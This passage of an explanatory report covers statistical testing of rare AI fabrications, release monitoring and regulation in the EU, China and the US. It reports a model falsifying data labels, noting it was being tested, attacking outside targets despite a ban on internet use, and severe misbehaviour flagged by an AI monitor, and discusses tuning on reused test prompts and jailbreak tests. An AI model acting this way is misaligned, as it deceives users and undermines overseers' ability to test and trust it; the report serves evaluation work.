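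The calculation so far assumes that the tester finds every accusation. If the judge catches only 90% of them, the test needs about 283,000 runs instead of 255,000. At a false-flag rate of 0.5%, the judge would also raise about 1,400 false flags, which people would have to recheck.

The company should also leave a margin for differences between the test and real use. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues were usually off by a factor of five at most. To allow for an error that large, the company would have to show a test rate below 1 in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 runs without a fabrication.

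### How a test loses its value

If a company repeats a test until its product passes, the 5% no longer holds. An assistant exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A company that expects to make ten attempts can divide the 5% among them, so that such an assistant has a 0.5% chance of passing each one. With no failures allowed, each attempt then takes about 53,000 runs. The company should also report failed attempts.

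After a failure, engineers will want to repair the assistant and test it again. The repaired version needs a complete new test because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that engineers can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If a change has no effect on the harm rate, testing the new version just repeats the previous test.

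Changing the judge can be just as damaging. Suppose a new judge misses half of the accusations. An assistant exactly at the limit would make about 25 accusations in 255,000 runs, but the judge would flag about 13, and the assistant would pass 90% of the time instead of 5%. A company that replaces its judge can measure the difference by running both judges on the same saved outputs. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its graders and policies change, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards.

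Testing at the wrong temperature can hide the problem completely. In the Marsh example, a test of 255,000 runs at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 would produce 0.08 accusations on average, so the assistant would pass almost every time even though the live product is five times over the limit. For reasoning models, the amount of reasoning also matters. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at avoiding factual errors, particularly at very low reasoning settings.

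Reused prompts favour a model that its developer has tuned on them. Suppose the assistant never makes a false accusation in cases that engineers used for tuning, but makes them at twice the limit in new cases. If 80% of the test cases are old, its average rate is only 0.4 times the limit, and it has about a 98% chance of passing the test that allows 17 failures. The company should draw new cases after tuning ends and keep them from the engineers. OpenAI took similar steps for Astra. In each of its fixed jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's refusals, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied training data. OpenAI also built several of its alignment tests after training had finished.

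One run per prompt is enough to estimate the average rate across prompts, but not the rate for any single prompt. Broadwater notes that safety benchmarks typically run each prompt only one to three times, often at temperature zero. With so few runs, testers can also rank models wrongly. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 runs per request.

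The company has to state whether its limit applies to the average rate across prompts or to every prompt. An average of 1 in 10,000 would allow 1 prompt in 5,000 to produce an accusation half the time. To exclude such prompts, the company could rerun every prompt that failed and set a separate limit on each one's failure rate.

### Rates too low to test

Ordinary testing can check a limit of 1 in 10,000, but limits for aircraft and nuclear plants are often far stricter. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few to keep both α and β low.

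Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test implies about the future. If an observer starts with no information about the failure rate, and a system then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the next failure-free period has only an even chance of being as long as the test. The same formula holds approximately when counting runs instead of time. After 30,000 clean summaries, the chance that the next 100,000 contain no false accusation is 30,000/130,000, or 23%. For a 95% chance of a clean month, the company would need 1.9 million clean runs, which would cost $95,000.

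Finding and repairing faults does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so engineers remove those early and spend longer and longer looking for the rest. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

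How far this applies to language models depends on how fast they can be tested. A flight control computer may process ten or more inputs a second, so it is hard to test it much faster than it runs in the air. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The lawsuit assistant is closer to this exception, because a company with enough computers could generate a month's summaries in a few hours.

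The obstacles then become the cost of the runs and the work of judging the answers. At 5 cents a run, showing a rate below 1 in 1.1 million, the limit for the medicine-leaflet assistant, would cost about $170,000, and showing a rate below 1 in a billion would cost $150 million. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and deny that it set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the judge then mattered more. If there is a 2% chance that a script hid every failure by sending the wrong settings or returning cached answers, more clean runs from the same script would not reduce that chance. Well-resourced laboratories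 make such mistakes too. OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

Standards bodies have taken different positions on numerical targets for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, aviation guidance gives no method for predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in some cases, and that engineers who merely follow a standard then may miss chances to reduce risk. A fabrication rate of around 1 in 10,000 is one of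 the measurable cases.

### Adding to the evidence from tests

#### Earlier versions and expert belief

A company may have reasons to trust a product before it runs any test. For example, all five earlier versions of the assistant may have met their limit. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion and a method succeeds n times out of n, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 6/7, or 86%, and even that assumes the new version resembles the old ones, which it might not if its underlying model is new.

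Expert judgement needs similar care. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that safety claims can rarely be made with certainty, so the uncertainty needs formal treatment. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the assistant's harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000, but has no view on how high the rate would be otherwise. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the assistant fails on every run. The probability that the next summary contains an accusation could then be as high as about 1%, almost entirely because of the expert's doubt.

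A clean test removes most of that doubt, because an assistant with a high failure rate would not have passed. After 30,000 clean runs, the worst-case probability that the next summary fails is about 1 in 99,000. Without the expert's belief, the formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives about 1 in 30,000. The belief lowers the probability by a factor of about three, but only if the 99% has a sound basis.

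#### Safeguards tested separately

Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance under which nuclear engineers could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Plants that needed a lower overall risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

The lawsuit company can use the same approach. Its goal is that at most 1 in 100,000 summaries reaches a user with a false accusation. Testing the whole product against that goal takes about 300,000 clean runs. If the final check catches at least 90% of false accusations, the model alone only has to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean runs to test. To test the check, the company can plant 29 false accusations in sound summaries and require it to catch them all, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a component that misses its target, so the combined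 result holds with at least 90% confidence.

The saving depends on the check catching the model's own errors as reliably as the planted ones. Experiments showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. If the check reads the same web page about another Marsh, it may accept the accusation for the same reason the model made it. If the check caught 50% of real errors instead of 90%, five times as many accusations would reach users. The tester should therefore also try the check on the model's own fabrications, which importance sampling can supply with less computation than ordinary runs.

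#### Staged release

In a staged release, a company first offers a product to a small group, then expands access if the results are good. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems might have less strict requirements early in their working life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence alone cannot settle.

Suppose the company starts with 10,000 real requests. If the assistant is exactly at its limit, the company would expect the model to produce one accusation, with a 10% chance that it gets past the check. Even 10,000 clean summaries would only put the upper bound on the model's rate at 3 in 10,000, so this stage is too small to prove that the assistant meets its limit, but it can reveal a badly wrong forecast. If the company forecast a rate of 1 in 20,000 from its tests and the true rate was 21 times higher, as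 in the worst GPT-5.4 forecast by Williams and colleagues, it would expect about 10 accusations.

The company should set a stopping rule beforehand. For example, it could pause the release if people confirm five accusations in the first 10,000 summaries, including those the check blocked. An assistant at the limit would trigger this rule by chance about 0.4% of the time. If the company found every accusation, an assistant at ten times the limit would trigger it 97% of the time.

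Each stage has to last long enough to produce this evidence. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. That may be long enough to find common faults in a heavily used product, but a specialised assistant with 100,000 requests a month would need longer.

Monitoring should continue after the last stage. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to hidden instructions may explain part of this. An assistant that passes in September could therefore be over its limit by November, even if its model has not been replaced.

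### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

System cards are the main public record of how developers test a model before release. The Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests, and several of its results come from many repeated runs. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied some of these results. The last column of the table gives the exact interval for each published count, or a one-sided bound where there were no failures.

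| Test | Failures / runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo: falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 17 / 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Apollo: the same task, with the harm of false labels explained | 0 / 20,000 | up to 0.015% |
| UK institute: simulated attacks on outside targets, with internet use explicitly forbidden | 2 / 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| OpenAI: severe misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 34 / 54,218 | 0.04% to 0.09% |

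Apollo's first result is the closest to the lawsuit problem, because Astra invented data on a small share of runs of one task. A test of 100 runs would have found no false labels 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels far more often, in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo does not regard the low failure rates it measured as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra often stated in its reasoning that someone was testing it.

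The coding result comes closest to realistic traffic. OpenAI took tasks its own employees had given to its coding agent and had each model write a new final turn. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. But an AI monitor raised the flags, the tasks came from employees rather than customers, and another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI treats the result more as a guide to risk inside the company than as a measure of safety for outside users.

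The card does not estimate how often Astra fabricates in ordinary use. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and warns that the error rates should be much higher than in production. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. If those figures come from this test, they are evidence of improvement on difficult conversations, but a deployer could not use them to predict how many false statements its customers will receive. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests of harmful requests, as it did in its card for GPT-5.2.

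OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for Astra's behaviour and says it introduced alignment tests that can block internal use. The card's sections on harmful requests, jailbreaks, hallucination and alignment give no maximum failure rate that would have stopped the release. The card does apply a formal threshold to cybersecurity, and Astra reached the level OpenAI calls Critical. That threshold concerns what the model can do rather than how often it makes a mistake.

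Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish predicted rates of misbehaviour in their system cards and later report how accurate the predictions were. They fixed their own predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. A developer could add a maximum rate to each prediction, and outsiders could check whether the model had stayed within it. The method would still miss very rare harms, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

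## What regulators require

A company that sets its own limit on the harm rate also chooses the test and the confidence level. Few legal rules prescribe any of the three. The table shows the main rules that could apply to a product like the lawsuit assistant in the European Union, China and the United States.

| Rule | Limit on failures | Sample size | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider sets its own | None | Automatic logs of events |
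| EU data protection law (GDPR) | None, but personal data must be accurate | None | Enough to demonstrate compliance |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | 10% of answers to test questions | At least 1,000 questions | Records of safety assessments |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | None, but advertised accuracy needs evidence | None | Only under orders against particular companies |

None of the four sets a confidence level.

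### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on testing, accuracy and logging cover only "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and the administration of justice. An assistant that helps judges research the facts of a case would probably be high-risk, but the same assistant sold only to law firms probably would not. Its provider's main duty under the Act would then be to ensure users are told that they are dealing with an AI system.

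The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly.

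#### Thresholds and accuracy

Under Article 9, a provider must test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, does not set a threshold, sample size or confidence level. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and for most listed uses the provider makes that judgement and assesses its own compliance.

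The words "prior defined" stop a company from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, and "probabilistic" suits an error that appears on only some runs. But a threshold is of little use unless the test is large enough to show whether the product meets it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, ties this level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The required level therefore rises as the industry improves, but if the industry never measures rare fabrications, no one faces much pressure to reduce them.

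The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires the provider to declare, in the instructions for use, the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. The choice of metric can hide a rare false accusation. Suppose each summary makes 50 factual claims, and the accusation against Daniel Marsh is the only kind of error. One accusation in 2,000 summaries is one false claim in 100,000, so the company could truthfully declare that 99.999% of claims are accurate. A court buying the system would learn much more from a declared rate of one false accusation per 2,000 summaries, and it could test that rate.

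Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could settle such questions. For example, a standard could fix the number of runs needed for a given threshold, or the way to measure an AI judge's errors. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the standards will set out how providers can comply and create a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. However, the standards are late, which is one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules. Until they appear, each provider has to work out for itself what a probabilistic threshold requires.

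#### Logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help monitor the system after release. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether a log must include the prompt, the output or the seed.

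A log of times and error codes would be useless to Marsh, because a fabricated accusation raises no error code. The logging requirement is better read as requiring a summariser's logs to include the summaries, since nobody could identify a false accusation without the text.

Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. OpenAI usually keeps logs for a much shorter period, 30 days. At the lawsuit assistant's volume, six months of complete logs would contain about 300 false accusations.

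#### Serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report each serious incident, however rare, as soon as it establishes a causal link between the incident and its system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

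The provider therefore doesn't have to reproduce the error first, and it couldn't rule out a likely link with a few clean reruns. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats even an indirect link as enough and uses an incorrect medical analysis as an example. A similar case would be a nurse giving a patient the wrong dose because the medicine-leaflet assistant had stated it incorrectly.

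It is less clear whether the accusation against Marsh would count as a serious incident. The definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Marsh would have to rely on the last of these, perhaps by arguing that the summary broke data protection law.

After reporting, the provider has to investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. An engineer who edited the hidden instructions without telling them, to see whether the accusation disappeared, could break this rule.

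The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, as the copy of the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little effect before then. The system for handling reports is also incomplete. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, found that the Commission had not published its final guidance on serious incidents and that several countries had yet to appoint authorities.

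#### A ban on "reproducible" output

One new rule bears directly on intermittent output. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If the provider did not intend the system for this, the ban applies only where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent it.

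The amended article does not specify how often an output must recur to be reproducible. A banned image that appears in 1 run out of 2,000 would probably recur only after many attempts. Such rare outputs fall outside the ban if "reproducible" means repeatable on demand, but within it if recurring over many runs is enough. In the second case, the dispute would be about whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the preamble, safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This is close to a test of the harm rate, but the preamble sets no threshold.

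### China's pass mark

China does set numerical criteria in its Standardization Administration's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate content for the public, especially those that can influence public opinion. It also supports their registration with the government. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory.

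The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy, and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all of them. The main text sets this pass mark, and an appendix of reference methods gives the sizes of the question banks and samples. The table's last column adds the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true failure rate for a service that only just passes with the smallest permitted sample.

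| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures in a bare pass | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 | 11.7% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% | 15 | 7.6% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% | 15 | 7.6% |

A narrow pass therefore does not show that the failure rate is within the limit. A service with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would pass slightly more than half the time. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 10%, a service could have at most 84 failures in 1,000 answers, a pass rate of 91.6%.

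At the lawsuit assistant's volume, a 10% failure rate would mean 10,000 false accusations a month. If the assistant only just passed, the upper bound on its failure rate would mean 11,700. It currently produces 50 a month, so it could become 200 times worse, reaching the 10% rate, and still have about an even chance of passing.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the questions target known risks. A service that fails on 10% of them probably fails less often in normal use, perhaps far less. But the standard sets no limit for normal use, and 1,000 questions are too few to measure a rate as low as the assistant's.

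Defamation also has little effect on the score. The bank needs only 20 questions on harm to a person's reputation, so a random 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about 10 of them. A model that defamed somebody in all 10 answers would lose one percentage point.

People and software must each check at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must pass each check. The software can use keywords or an AI classifier. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, but it only has to cover the political, social and discrimination risks, not defamation. A person could check the Marsh summary better than the software could, but only with the court papers at hand. The test doesn't require repeating a question, so it can't distinguish a question that always fails from one that failed by chance.

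The two refusal tests are the best part of the design. A company can't pass by making its model refuse everything, because the model must also answer at least 95% of the sampled questions on the legitimate list. The standard also calls for a new safety assessment after each important model update. It calls for monthly updates to the question banks too, which make it harder to tune a model to old questions.

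### False personal data and the duty of accuracy

If Marsh lived in the EU, he could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) before the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. It applies to a law firm's assistant as well as a court's, and makes no exception for occasional errors.

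Regulators began receiving complaints about ChatGPT soon after its release. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Poland's regulator opened an investigation after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented biographical details. The best-known complaints come from noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it did not have the information. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data and told the complainant that correction was impossible. It could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

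The complaint has moved slowly. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not its alone to decide, and a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took it up in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending 19 months after filing. Complaints can also end without a ruling. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2026) documents a complaint against OpenAI's Irish company that was forwarded from the Netherlands. The complainant withdrew it after a settlement.

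noyb's second complaint was about a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence, as Fortune (2025) reports. None of this had happened.

By the time noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. According to Dawn (2025), noyb maintained that the false information remained in the system and that a small disclaimer about mistakes was not enough. The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce had similarly concluded in 2024 that warning users about unreliable answers is helpful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

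#### When the answer varies or has changed

The duty of accuracy is easiest to apply to a single output. A summary that says Marsh forged a certificate is inaccurate personal data even if the next 1,999 summaries are correct, and a later fix does not make the old summary accurate. Holmen has a copy of the answer he received, so he can show what ChatGPT said without getting it to repeat the answer.

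Correcting the model is harder, because there may be no false record to correct. The assistant can call Marsh a forger after producing one unlikely word, even if that claim is stored nowhere in the model. noyb's argument that false information remains in the system better fits a model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it consistently. The date of birth error could be intermittent or consistent. If ChatGPT gave a different wrong date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Tauman Kalai, OpenAI had no single date to replace. The practical remedy was then the one noyb suggested, an answer saying that the information is missing.

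The change in Holmen's case also depends on whether web search is on. Search puts accurate pages into the model's input but does not alter what the model would write without them. To find out whether OpenAI had corrected the error, a regulator would have to run the original question many times with search on and many times with it off.

No number of clean runs could show that the error will never return, so no one could verify compliance with a demand for perfect accuracy. The GDPR's wording on correction, "every reasonable step", suggests a more workable duty. A company that learns of a false accusation could add a filter for it, make it as rare as is practical, and keep the test results as evidence.

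### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that limits how often an AI system may fabricate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Deception cases depend on what a company claims. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of promising the equivalent of a human lawyer without testing whether its output was that good. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The next year the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found the detector 53% accurate on general text. The order requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim.

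If the company in the lawsuit advertised that its assistant never invents facts, its own logs would prove the claim false. It would have nothing to substantiate if it advertised no figure, so the substantiation rule penalizes false rates but also gives companies a reason not to publish any. Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy.

The FTC can bring an unfairness case without showing that the company made a claim. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A fabrication that looks exactly like a sound answer is hard to avoid, and the last condition resembles the cost comparison in a negligence case. Because Marsh is not the company's customer, the FTC would have a simpler case on behalf of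 the lawyers who relied on the summary.

The FTC can also demand records. In 2023 it asked OpenAI about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or disparaging statements about real people. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency can learn a harm rate this way if the company has measured it or kept the logs.

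The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments concern how companies organise their safety work, but the coming standards could call for companies to set failure limits and state the confidence of their tests, which auditors could then check.

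The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers the most relevant statistical guidance, but following it is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends reporting measurements with their uncertainty and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A 2026 NIST report on statistical models for AI evaluation (AI 800-3) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because the questions are a sample. In China's test, for example, a score on 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 is better evidence of how a model would perform on the whole bank than of how it would perform on users' questions.

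### Regulating the rate, the process or the incident

China's 90% pass mark limits the failure rate, Articles 9 and 12 mostly regulate the company's process, and incident reports and data protection complaints deal with individual outputs.

The case for limiting the rate is that it restricts the harm itself, lets the company choose its own methods, and lets a regulator test the product without trusting internal documents. China's limit is weak because 10% is far too high for a serious fabrication, not because it limits a rate. A far stricter limit, such as the lawsuit company's 1 in 10,000, is still affordable to check.

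A single limit is hard to choose because products handle very different numbers of requests. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 10 false accusations a month from an assistant with 100,000 monthly requests and 10,000 from one with 100 million. A limit of 10 a month for every company would let one with 1,000 monthly requests make a false accusation in 1% of its answers. The regulator also has to define the harm and the mix of prompts, and companies will tune their products to whatever it chooses. Rate limits therefore work best for a harm that is easy to define and check, such as a stated dose that differs from the one in the medicine's leaflet.

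Process rules are better suited to products for which nobody yet knows the right limit, and to failures too rare to test for. Article 9 can cover both an assistant for judges and a system that screens job applicants without the legislature setting a numerical limit for either. Following process rules also produces the logs and test results that any other approach needs. But a company can follow every step and still choose a lenient threshold. Publishing the threshold, the number of runs and the failures found would make a lenient threshold much harder to hide, and would take little extra work once the company had done the test.

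The argument for incident rules is that real users find failures nobody thought to test for. It does little for Marsh that 1,999 other summaries were correct, but under incident rules one confirmed fabrication is enough to act on, however low the rate, and the person it names can get a remedy.

But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because few recipients complain. If the lawsuit company stopped relying on its one complaint a month and used a monitor that found 45 of the 50 false accusations made each month, it would report 45 times as many incidents with the same model. A regulator who ranked companies by their number of reports would therefore penalize those that monitor their models most thoroughly.

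A single report also doesn't show how often the harm occurs. To find out, the regulator could ask for a statistical replay under the recorded conditions. Article 73 already requires a risk assessment after each report, so the Commission could recommend such a test in its guidance without a new law. A prompt that failed half the time would justify an immediate block. If it failed once in 2,000 runs, the regulator could ask what threshold the company had set before release and how many runs the company had used to test against that threshold.
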